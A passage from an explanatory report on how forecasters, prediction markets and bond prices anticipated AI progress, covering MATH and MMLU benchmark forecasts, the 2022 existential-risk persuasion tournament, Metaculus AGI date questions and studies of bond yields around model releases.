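The actual best scores as of June 2022 were 50.3% on MATH, by Google's Minerva, and 67.5% on MMLU, which DeepMind's Chinchilla had reached in March. Both were far into the upper tail of the forecasts. According to an article in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about AI, the forecasters had thought any MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. Minerva's score was almost as high as their forecast for 2025.

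Results on the other two benchmarks fell within the forecasters' range. Progress was somewhat faster than forecast on recognising actions in video, and somewhat slower on classifying images that an attacker had altered to fool the system. The large errors were therefore limited to language models.

### How Minerva reached 50%

Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, further trained PaLM, Google's largest general language model, on scientific papers and on web pages containing mathematics. They kept the formulas, which earlier data collection had often stripped out. The model wrote out its working before answering. It attempted each problem 64 times, and the most common final result was used as its answer.

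| System | MATH score |
|---|---|
| Best published result before Minerva | 6.9% |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 8.8% |
| The same model after training on mathematical text | 33.6% |
| The same, taking the most common of 64 answers | 50.3% |

A version with 62 billion parameters reached 43.4%, passing the 40% mark with roughly 10²⁴ times fewer parameters than the 2021 trend had implied. The MATH team had been right that new methods were necessary, but nobody had a good way to forecast when they would arrive. One of them, having models write out their working before answering, had looked useless in 2021 because it lowered their scores.

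Google published Minerva on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts came due. If it had come out a day later, the official result for 2022 would probably have been 6.9%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked a little too optimistic. This is a good reason not to read much into a single yearly result. But the forecasters would still have underestimated progress, because Minerva would then have counted towards 2023, for which they expected 21%.

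Forecasters also had no trend to extend, since MATH was only a few months old and had one published set of scores, but they did have precedents from other tests. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, scores rose from 7.3% in the original paper to 49% within a year. A forecaster who had looked at a dozen new benchmarks would probably still have put the median for MATH well below 50%, while giving much more probability to high scores.

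### Forecasting June 2023

Metaculus users began answering *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) on 4 July 2022, four days after Minerva came out. Steinhardt had urged machine-learning researchers to write down their own forecasts, and he wrote down his in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) on 17 July, after an hour-long exercise with his research group.

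He estimated progress on MATH in two ways. He listed improvements that seemed within reach, such as a better way than majority voting to choose among a model's answers, and guessed that together they would add about 21 points if a large laboratory tried. He also extrapolated from the record, which had risen by about 2.9 points a month and would reach 85% by June 2023 at that pace. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after an early jump, so he assumed 60% of that pace, which gave 71%. He put a 12% chance on no significant progress. He raised his median from 71% to 73% because the Metaculus crowd was at 74%.

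The Hypermind forecasters were also updating their forecasts, and their questions stayed open until mid-August. The table compares the July medians with the results. Gains are relative to the June 2022 records of 50.3% and 67.5%.

| Source | MATH, June 2023 | Gain in a year | MMLU, June 2023 | Gain in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | 64.1% | 14 points | 72.5% | 5 points |
| Steinhardt | 73% | 23 points | 82% | 15 points |
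| Metaculus crowd | 74% | 24 points | about 82% | about 15 points |
| Result | 69.6% | 19 points | 86.4% | 19 points |

Forecast gains measure the update better than forecast scores do. Everyone's forecast for MATH had to jump after Minerva, because a record can't fall, but forecasters could still misjudge the pace from there. In 2021 Hypermind's forecasters expected MATH scores to rise by about 8 points between June 2022 and June 2023. After Minerva they expected 14, and the actual gain was 19. Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd slightly overestimated the gain.

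All three underestimated progress on MMLU, and the result fell well outside Hypermind's predicted range. Steinhardt had said publicly in July that Hypermind's median of 72.5% looked too low. His reason was that Minerva scored 75.0% on the science and mathematics subjects, which make up a third of MMLU, while Chinchilla scored 54.9% on them. A single model that combined these existing models' strengths, matching Minerva on those subjects and Chinchilla on the rest, would score 74.2%. By October, Google's Flan-PaLM had reached 75.2%.

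Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, scored all the forecasters. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his own forecast distribution, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower, and the MMLU result fell at the 66th. He ranked the Metaculus crowd slightly above himself and Hypermind last.

Two results near the middle of Steinhardt's distributions are encouraging, but they count for less than two independent successes because both records came from GPT-4, OpenAI's model of March 2023. He had also moved his MATH forecast towards the crowd's, and he was the judge of any ambiguity in the MATH question, which he admitted was "a bit sketchy".

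He also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. He estimated that the MATH gain came mostly from a bigger and better-trained model (about 9 points) and from training it on its own correct step-by-step solutions (about 8). He had foreseen a larger model and better step-by-step reasoning, but had expected the reasoning gains to come from better prompts. He had forgotten that larger models usually get more training data, and that a new system can be worse than the old one in some respects. GPT-4, for example, had much less specialised mathematical training.

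The 69.6% result also depended on the question's rules. The same OpenAI paper described a method that would have raised it to about 80%, above every median in the table, but Steinhardt disqualified the method because its training had used data that the rules excluded. In August 2023 another paper reported 84.3% with GPT-4 writing and running its own code, and readers of Steinhardt's post argued over whether a test meant for people without calculators should allow that. The verdict "slightly too optimistic about MATH" is therefore fair for the question as written, but doubtful as a judgment of what AI could do.

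### Excuses for Hypermind

Low pay may have made Hypermind's forecasts for 2022 and 2023 worse, but a well-paid team also underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark. Hypermind's prize pool was $5,000 per benchmark, spread over four years and many people. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a small team with a strong forecasting record and a particular interest in AI, to forecast the MATH score in 2026. Samotsvety gave about a 75% chance that the record would still be below 50.3% in 2026, but Minerva reached that score in 2022.

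Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Forecasters couldn't always allow for a small chance of a very high score, which could have worsened their forecasting scores. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, estimated a 40% chance that without the limit the June 2022 result on MMLU would have fallen inside his 90% interval. On MATH he hadn't used all the width the software allowed, and he thought it 90% likely that the 50.3% result would have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. The limit is therefore a plausible explanation for the miss on MMLU but a weak one for the miss on MATH, and it doesn't explain why the medians were so low on either benchmark. Another participant suspected that a display of current scores next to the question had pulled less informed forecasters downwards, which might explain the low medians.

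The same participant asked whether Hypermind's 2023 figures included forecasts from the year before that people had never revised. Nobody seems to have answered, but the figures give some evidence against this. Old forecasts would have distorted MATH more than MMLU, because the 2021 forecast of 21% was 29 points below a score that Minerva had already reached. Yet Hypermind's MATH forecast was reasonable and its MMLU forecast was not. Stale forecasts could still be the cause if people returned to the MATH question, which had produced the larger miss, and left MMLU alone, which would itself be a failure to update.

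The same participant wrote that they had stayed out of the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score "many months before the public". Some of the forecasters' uncertainty about the 2023 result came from not knowing a score that a laboratory had already measured, as with DeepMind's private tests of AlphaGo.

### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022, overlapping with Steinhardt's second round. According to the institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the 169 participants were 80 superforecasters (generalists with a strong record in earlier tournaments) and 89 experts on AI, biological, nuclear or other risks.

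The tournament's main subject was the chance of global catastrophe by 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit such questions badly, because the stakes are extreme and feedback on accuracy comes slowly. The organisers therefore paid people for short-run accuracy, for persuasive written arguments, and for correctly predicting what other participants would say. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), each person first forecast alone. Superforecasters and experts then debated in separate groups. Finally, the organisers combined superforecaster groups with expert groups, and the superforecasters and experts debated each other before forecasting again.

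The 59 questions included the best scores on MATH and MMLU in 2024 and 2030. Participants gave five percentiles of their forecast distribution, from the 5th to the 95th. They typically submitted first-stage answers in July, just after Minerva was announced, and final answers in October, so the tournament recorded many people's forecasts before and after they had absorbed the news.

The superforecasters' first 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, so they saw only a 5% chance of a score more than five points above what Minerva had already achieved. Most of them almost certainly didn't know about Minerva, and some may have run out of time to look. Like the surveyed researchers who forecast poker, they started from a mistaken view of what AI could already do. The experts' first forecasts were much higher, but Steinhardt points out that they may have heard about Minerva in time.

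By the final stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile had risen to between 89% and 95%, judging by Steinhardt's comparison of it with later Metaculus forecasts. At least one participant drew on Steinhardt's first review when forecasting, quoting the 50.3% result against the 12.7% forecast and calling it "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

The revision was large and in the right direction, but not large enough. Barnett (2021) had asked Metaculus users a similar question in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, and its answer on 1 January 2025 was 94.8%. In 2025 the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, which gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual results. The third benchmark, QuALITY, tests understanding of long passages of text.

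| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups gave even less to the olympiad gold medal of 2025.

If these figures are the chance each group gave to a score at least as high as the real one, a perfectly calibrated group's figures would be spread evenly between 0 and 100%. All three of the superforecasters' figures are 20.1% or lower. A calibrated group would get three figures that low less than 1% of the time if the results were independent, and about 20% of the time if they always rose and fell together. The true probability is in between, because the same few models set the records on all three tests. The same calculation for the experts gives 8% to 44%, which is not strong evidence of bad forecasting. The superforecasters probably underestimated progress, even after one correction.

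The experts' 21.4% probability for MATH doesn't fit well with Steinhardt's summary, which put their 95th percentile at 95% and so implied only about a 5% chance of a score of 94.8% or higher. The difference probably arises because the institute worked from each individual's probabilities. A few people who expected very high scores would raise an average a lot but barely move a median.

### Why a trend line was hard to beat

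Across the 38 questions settled by mid-2025, individual superforecasters and experts did not beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

The rules' good results don't mean that extending the trend would have forecast MATH, because the 38 questions also covered bioweapons, energy and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Extending the MATH trend after Minerva gave 85% for June 2023, about 15 points too high. Extending the MMLU trend, which Steinhardt put at 1.2 points a month, gave about 82%,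 some 4 points too low. Steinhardt's habit of starting from the trend and then assuming slower progress did better on MATH. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast in a different survey came within a point of the 2025 result on one very hard mathematics benchmark.

Forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, so they were more accurate on AI, where progress was fast, and less accurate on climate technology, where it was slow.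 Overall the two groups were about equally accurate. Part of the experts' lead on AI may therefore come from a general tendency to expect more from technology.

### Did experts or generalists do worse?

Steinhardt's two reviews appear to disagree about how machine-learning experts compare with other forecasters. In 2022 he wrote that the typical machine-learning researcher had probably done even worse than the Hypermind forecasters. In 2023 he ranked the tournament's AI experts above both sets of superforecasters. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) presents the difference as a trend, in which machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year while superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

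But the two reviews covered different experts. No machine-learning researchers had registered forecasts in 2021, so Steinhardt inferred their views from hallway conversations and from his own surprise that Hypermind expected 52% by 2025, since he believed he was more bullish than most of his colleagues. The 2022 experts gave numerical distributions with some money at stake. Steinhardt thinks this effort explains part of the difference, and that experts willing to put a forecast on record are more likely than others to be right.

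The generalists differed too. Steinhardt had chosen Hypermind over Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the original superforecasting research. He later said that "superforecasters" are not a uniform group, and that the ones he got seemed weak on AI questions or weren't trying hard enough. It also isn't clear how much the tournament's AI experts knew about machine learning. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes him saying that experts seemed to qualify by having some respectable publication on one of the risks.

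The first round was also held before Minerva and the second after it. In 2021, inside knowledge of the field mostly meant knowing that models were terrible at mathematics and that making them bigger barely helped, which was misleading. A year later, it meant having read the Minerva paper. Experts could therefore look worse before the surprise and better after it without anyone's judgement having changed. Steinhardt, the only researcher on record in both years, did improve.

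### Four months of argument

The tournament also tested whether discussion would bring experts and superforecasters closer together. Experts ended with a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and superforecasters with 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither group materially changed the other's views. They argue that this would be puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence, but makes more sense if people look for confirmation of what they already believe when an embarrassing result is unlikely to arrive soon. They add that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future.

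Participants give more mundane reasons. McCluskey thought that 59 questions spread the debate too thin, and that many superforecasters saw the recent advances as another round of hype. In the comments on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the arguments in the meantime. Another had wanted calls instead of comment threads. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters, so the experts who remained were probably not typical of those who signed up.

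When discussion did shift forecasts about AI, it sometimes made them less accurate. According to a reader of the Planned Obsolescence article who looked up the full report, the experts' forecasts for the cost of the most expensive training run began well above the superforecasters' and fell after the two groups talked, while the superforecasters' rose only slightly. Both groups ended up expecting the largest run of 2030 to cost between $100 million and $180 million. Astral Codex Ten reports that by mid-2023 a leak had put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million, already above the superforecasters' median of $35 million for 2024.

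The lack of movement on extinction is weaker evidence of a failure to update than it appears, because benchmark results had little power to change those views. The median superforecaster gave a 13% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour across the board, would exist by 2070. Asked to assume that it would, the median superforecaster raised the chance of extinction from AI only from 0.38% to 1%. Those two answers roughly imply a risk of 0.29% without AGI by then. If the benchmark surprises had persuaded someone with these views to double the chance of AGI to 26%, their estimate of extinction risk should have risen only to about 0.47%. A large update about AI progress would therefore have barely changed the forecast of extinction. When the institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4, most of them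 kept their forecasts. This could be consistent, but only if they were right that even AGI would be very unlikely to kill everyone.

The questions resolved so far also can't show which side to trust about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their long-run estimates of risk. The accuracy scores combine questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, so they are weak evidence about whether the best AI forecasters hold unusual views about AI's dangers. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

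## Crowd forecasts and markets after GPT-3 and later models

Most participants in the 2022 tournament revised their forecasts once or twice and then stopped. Metaculus users can revise theirs on any day, so the site's record also shows when they changed their minds. The record covers GPT-3, one of the bigger surprises of the period.

In May 2020, OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model (a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text) with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. It could often do a new task, such as translating a sentence or adding two numbers, after seeing a few examples in the prompt, with no further training. This surprised people because OpenAI had achieved this mainly by making an existing design bigger, which anyone with enough money could do again. Few people seem to have put a probability on such a system beforehand, so the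 best measure of the surprise is how much people changed their forecasts about other things in response.

### Two questions about general AI

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) is the easier of Metaculus's two main questions. To qualify, a single system must pass a basic Turing test (judges chat with it and can't tell it from a person), interpret ambiguous sentences, do well on the maths section of the SAT, and explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1980s video game.

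*When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) set a harder standard. According to the copy of the rules in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, the system must get through a two-hour conversation with judges who try to expose it and can send images and audio. It must also control a robot that assembles a complicated model car from instructions, and average at least 90% across MMLU's subjects. Alexander adds that it must pass programming interviews.

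The table gives the crowd's median date for each question.

| When | Easier question | Harder question |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 or 2055 | not yet open |
| After GPT-3, 2020 | 2033 | no reading |
| About spring 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| By February 2025 | no reading | April 2030 |
| By June 2025 | February 2027 | no reading |
| Mid-October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 |
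| March 2026 | April 2028 | August 2032 |
| By June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Between July and October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The dates up to spring 2023 come from Alexander and from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, which give different starting points. Later dates come from Metaculus and from Longterm Wiki's copies of Metaculus pages.

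### The drop in 2022

The Decoder reported in spring 2023 that the harder date had moved about 25 years earlier in a single year, and suggested that recent advances in language models were the reason. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out during that year, but much of the movement came before them. Alexander found that the easier date dropped steeply around April 2022 and then stayed about the same, with ChatGPT and GPT-4 making little difference. In the 2023 forum thread *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, one commenter described the harder date similarly, as a very steep update in early 2022 followed by a fairly flat line.

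Metaculus users revised their forecasts more than six months before ChatGPT's release, while the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys made their big revision only after it.

In April 2022, Google published PaLM, which resembled GPT-3 but used more computing power. Its results fitted the trend that earlier work on scaling had predicted. In May, DeepMind published Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. Most commenters on Metaculus pointed to Google. One, TryingToPredictFuture, wrote that the company could now turn its money into smarter AI almost automatically, with "no performance ceiling in sight". Another, Tenobrus, acknowledged that the results were predictable but said they still removed uncertainty about whether the trend would hold.

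Tenobrus is right in principle, but a rough calculation shows how uncertain forecasters must have been. Suppose that if scaling kept working, the easier milestone would have a constant chance of arriving each year and a median wait of eight years, which is roughly where the crowd ended up. Suppose also that if scaling stopped working, the milestone would never arrive. A forecaster who was 80% sure of scaling would have had a median wait of about 11 years, so becoming certain that it worked would shorten the wait by only three years. To start from a 20-year wait, as the crowd did, a forecaster would have needed to put about 40% on scaling failing, or more if failure meant only a delay.

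The crowd had a lot of doubt about a trend that GPT-3 had already extended a long way, so an overdue correction fits the facts better than Alexander's view that PaLM only confirmed what everybody half believed. At the time, TemetNosce, one of the site's top 100 forecasters, called the crowd "wildly out of line with progress in the field beforehand".

### Did the crowd overreact to GPT-3?

Alexander thinks users over-updated in the earlier part of the record. He says they cut 20 years from the date after GPT-3, added 15 back "for approximately no reason", and then cut it below its previous low in response to unsurprising papers. The October 2042 reading implies that they had added back closer to ten years by early 2022, though the date may have peaked earlier.

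The median date moved ten to 15 years later in under two years, much faster than a correct median should move just because nothing has happened yet. The change also doesn't seem to be a response to disappointing results. A commenter in the *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* thread noted that the date for the harder question drifted later throughout 2021, even though much of that year's research supported the idea that bigger models would keep getting better.

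One of the two moves was probably a mistake, and later events suggest it was the retreat. By late 2026 the crowd expected the easier milestone in September 2027. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, said in February 2026 that different models had already met three of the four tests and only the Atari game remained. On that evidence, 2033 was a little too late, but it was much better than any of the crowd's forecasts over the following year and a half. Users did not make that update again until 2022.

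This verdict depends on hindsight, and a forecast date can be about right for bad reasons. Few people were forecasting in 2020, and the median forecast doesn't show whether they had thought about scaling or were just impressed by GPT-3.

### Who was forecasting

The Decoder reports that the number of people forecasting the easier question grew from about 20 to 747 by spring 2023. By late 2026 it was about 1,800. The starting date therefore reflects the views of about 20 people, a tiny minority of those forecasting three years later.

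A median forecast can jump without anybody changing their mind. If 11 people say 2050 and nine say 2030, the median is 2050. If three newcomers then say 2030, the median becomes 2030. Real forecasts are more spread out, so newcomers move the median less, but without the individual forecasts, nobody can say how much of the 2022 drop came from them.

Metaculus also gives more weight to recent forecasts. As a rule of thumb, if *n* people have forecast a question, about √*n* new forecasts can move the crowd's date substantially. With 298 people that is about 18 forecasts, and in one week when nearly that many arrived, the crowd's date for general AI moved from 2043 to 2039. The weighting lets the crowd react quickly, but it also gives that week's visitors a lot of influence over the date, and they are often people excited by news. But it is a poor explanation for the drop over 2022 as a whole.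 If a few excited visitors had caused that drop, it should have faded as others came back, and four years later it hasn't.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI, gave a different explanation, which Alexander quotes approvingly. Kokotajlo returned to the question in April and May 2022 after two years without forecasting on it. He said he hadn't updated much on recent events, because he already expected general AI soon, and had mostly just thought the question through again. In his view, "splashy events" cause people to revisit their forecasts and argue about them, so updates cluster around the news even when the news isn't the reason. His return would have pulled the crowd's date earlier even if he had learned nothing from PaLM.

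ChatGPT barely moved the forecast date for the easier question, although no earlier AI release had received as much publicity. If forecast dates had dropped only because releases prompted people to think, ChatGPT should have caused the biggest drop. Possibly everyone inclined to think hard had already done so that spring, but it seems more likely that Metaculus users care about research papers and had seen them months before the public noticed.

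One commenter in the *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* thread disagreed, writing that for most people the public release was the real news. The commenter argued that earlier reports about AI had sounded as breathless as reports about crypto scams, and that people could tell GPT-4 apart from a disappointment like IBM's Watson only by using it. This argument fits the surveyed researchers better than it fits the Metaculus crowd.

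A third Metaculus question asks whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040. It is useful because it asks for a probability and doesn't depend on a list of tests. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, report that the crowd's answer fluctuated from 2016 until early 2022. It rose steeply from January to June 2022, rose again after ChatGPT, and has been above 95% since autumn 2023. ChatGPT mattered, but the rise began about three months before PaLM, so no single paper can explain all of it.

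### After 2023

In the same thread, one reader fitted a straight line to the harder question's predicted dates and found that they were moving earlier by about 5.5 years per year. If that continued, the predicted date would meet the present in October 2025. Using only the data from 2022 onwards, the rate was 16 years per year and the meeting point was 31 October 2023. Both dates have passed, and the question is still open. The date Metaculus users predicted at the time, October 2031, remains plausible. Someone who had concluded from the steady drift that the crowd was updating too little, and had extrapolated the trend, would have done much worse than the crowd.

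After spring 2023 the dates mostly moved later again. The date for the easier milestone slipped from January 2026 to June 2028 over about three years, a pace that is possible for a forecaster who updates correctly. But it slipped by 16 months in the 12 months from June 2025 to June 2026, while AI was improving quickly.

The rules of the question probably explain much of this. TemetNosce wrote in 2022 that he was less worried about whether an AI could pass the tests within a decade than about "whether any given AI will do all these tests". By 2026 that had become the main uncertainty. A single system has to pass all four tests, and somebody has to run a leading model through an old video game and publish the result. The forecast date for the easier question now depends partly on whether forecasters expect anyone to do this.

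The harder date is a better guide to opinion, although its criteria include the robot. Between June and the last reading in 2026, the forecast moved 27 months earlier, to November 2030. The crowd also became more certain. The middle half of its probability covered almost 17 years at the end of October 2025, from October 2028 to June 2045, but less than nine years in the last reading, from March 2028 to October 2036.

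Forecasts on related questions are still inconsistent. In the last reading, the crowd expected general AI about 38 months after the weaker kind, but expected superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, only 28 months after the weaker kind. A superintelligent system should be able to do whatever the general AI question requires, so it shouldn't come first. Forum users complained about this in 2023. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a different and smaller group answers the superintelligence question, and a median gap needn't equal the gap between two medians. Part of the discrepancy probably also comes from forecasters who expect AI's robotic abilities to lag behind its intellectual ones. The discrepancy has shrunk since October 2025, when the figures were 68 and 33 months.

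### The record on resolved questions

Neither general AI question has resolved, so the crowd's record on smaller questions is the only direct test of its accuracy. The largest set comes from the AI Progress tournament, which the charity Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. The tournament had 111 questions about topics such as benchmark scores, computing power, numbers of research papers and company revenue, with forecasts made from six months to more than six years ahead. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had resolved clearly.

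The crowd's average log score when the questions closed was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all of the site's resolved questions with numerical answers. Spreading probability evenly over the allowed range scores zero, so the crowd did only a little better than a forecaster who knew nothing. It beat the even spread on about 70% of the questions.

A Metaculus employee pointed out that the 70.1% is less bad than it sounds. A perfect forecast for the sum of two dice beats an even spread over the 11 possible totals only two times in three, because the dice sometimes land on an unlikely total. Many of the AI questions also closed more than a year before the answer was known, which is unusual for the site and makes them harder to forecast. Neither point explains the whole gap.

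The direction of the errors is more informative about updating. Across all 69 questions, the crowd's forecasts were not consistently too high or too low. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Its forecasts of economic measures were slightly too high, though the difference could be due to chance. The computing questions are a poor measure of AI because they mostly concerned the world's top supercomputers, which scientists use largely for simulations.

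An earlier analysis, from July 2021, of 64 resolved AI questions found weak evidence that the crowd expected slightly too much progress. That seems to contradict the view that the crowd always underestimated progress, but the mix of questions may explain it. Forecasters could have been too optimistic about papers and supercomputers and too cautious about what the models could do. The analysis also came before the jumps of 2022, and most of the tournament's questions came due before ChatGPT's release or soon after it.

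The caution may since have spread to economic questions. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters also expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. The comparison with Metaculus is loose because the forecasters and questions are different.

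Vasco Grilo, a forecaster, compared Metaculus's record on AI questions with its record on all questions. Using 1,373 resolved yes/no questions, 56 of them about AI, he measured how far the crowd beat Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula that estimates an event's chance from how often it has happened before. The crowd's advantage was 0.88 on AI questions and 1.25 on all questions. The AI advantage was therefore about 70% as large, though Alexander describes it as about half as large. The gap might mean that AI is unusually hard to predict, or that Metaculus's questions about it are harder.

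### Bond yields around model releases

Investors lose money when they are wrong, while Metaculus users lose points, so economists have looked for signs of investors' beliefs about AI in the prices of US government bonds. These bonds are among the most heavily traded assets in the world. A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it now and holds it until it matures. When more people want the bond, its price rises and its yield falls.

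The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish explain why expectations about AI should affect bond yields. People have less reason to save today if they expect AI to make them much richer in 20 years, or if they expect it to kill them. Either belief should reduce demand for bonds and raise their inflation-adjusted yields.

Andrews and Farboodi tracked yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They covered the 30 trading days before and after each release. They used a regression to divide each day's movement among nearby releases, because 16 of the dates were in 2025 and the periods overlap heavily. To see what chance alone would produce, they repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years.

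Bond yields fell around the releases, whereas the simple theory predicts a rise if investors were becoming more convinced that AI would transform the economy. At some maturities, the average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points and lasted about six weeks. After correcting for the number of bonds tested, random dates would produce a fall that large only about 4% of the time with a window of 15 trading days on each side. With the 30-day window, the figure was 13%, which is not convincing.

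They then sorted the releases by how the crowd's median date on the harder Metaculus question moved. It moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13. Almost all of the fall in yields came around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier. In the shorter window, random dates would produce a fall that large less than 1% of the time. Larger Metaculus revisions also tended to come with larger falls in yields. For ten-year bonds, the rank correlation was 0.5 in the shorter window but 0.15 in the longer one.

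In a small sample, one or two odd events could be responsible for the result. GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude model came out four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, which disrupted the bond market by itself. The fall in yields held up when any single date was removed, but removing some combinations of two or three dates made it statistically insignificant. It also held up after controlling for economic news, stock-market volatility and the general mood of news coverage. An earlier version by Andrews and Farboodi covered only releases in 2023 and 2024. When they looked at 2025 separately, the direction was the same, which is some evidence that the pattern was not a fluke, since they had already published it.

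Björkegren (2025) found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that yields fell around the release of closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, but rose around the release of open models, which anyone can download.

### What the price moves reveal

The bond results are good evidence that investors pay attention to AI, but working out exactly what they believe about it is much harder. Government bonds have no direct connection to any AI company, so their movement around model releases suggests that investors think AI matters for the whole economy.

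Andrews and Farboodi tried a simple model in which one typical investor sets all prices. Under that model, each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or 1.5 points over the 30 releases. Alternatively, each release lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or an end to scarcity, by about 0.1 percentage points, or 2.9 points in total. Investors would then have had to start out believing that the yearly chance was at least 2.9%. Neither result seems likely, and Andrews and Farboodi regard the model's assumptions as too restrictive.

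Yields could also fall because investors have become more optimistic about AI. Good news about AI might make shareholders richer while people who mostly hold safe bonds expect to earn less, and so save more. It might enrich wealthy people, who save a larger share of what they receive. Or it might improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer, as Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) suggest in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. Andrews and Farboodi found that the cost of insuring against a US government default hardly moved around releases, which counts against the last explanation but leaves the other two possible.

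The S&P 500 and the shares of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, moved about the same way around model releases as around random dates, so stock prices are inconclusive evidence of whether forecasters updated correctly.

The average fall in yields around the releases means either that the news was better than expected for three years or that investors kept underestimating it, and thirty overlapping events aren't enough to tell which. Even the 13 "disappointing" releases may have been good news, because the Metaculus probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around them, compared with 1.3 around the other 17. That would also explain why yields didn't rise around the 13.

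The data are only weak evidence about whether investors overreacted. Yields stayed low for about six weeks after a model release, so investors didn't quickly change their minds, but six weeks is a short time to test a belief about the economy in 2045. Bond yields also can't be checked against an outcome the way a date forecast on Metaculus can, because they can stay low for many reasons unrelated to AI.

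Prediction markets avoid some of these problems because a contract that pays $1 if an event happens has a price that is easy to read as a probability, but that price is misleading for distant events. If savings accounts pay 4% a year, a contract that is certain to pay $1 in nine years is worth only about 70 cents today, unless the exchange pays interest on the money. Forecasts also depend on how the event is defined. When Metaculus's harder date stood at about 2030, traders on Manifold, a site that uses play money, gave general AI an even chance of arriving before 2028, under a different definition. Interest distorts prices much less in markets on events a few months away, such as AI winning an olympiad gold medal, and these markets resolve soon enough for anyone to check the price against the result.

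## Olympiad mathematics and what forecasters then expected of research mathematics

Since 2021, forecasting sites have carried questions about an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and the contest is held every July, so forecasts can be checked against results each year. The IMO is the leading mathematics competition for secondary-school students, and each country can send a team of six. Contestants have four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems. They write full proofs, and markers score each one from 0 to 7, so the maximum is 42 points.

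### How gold is set

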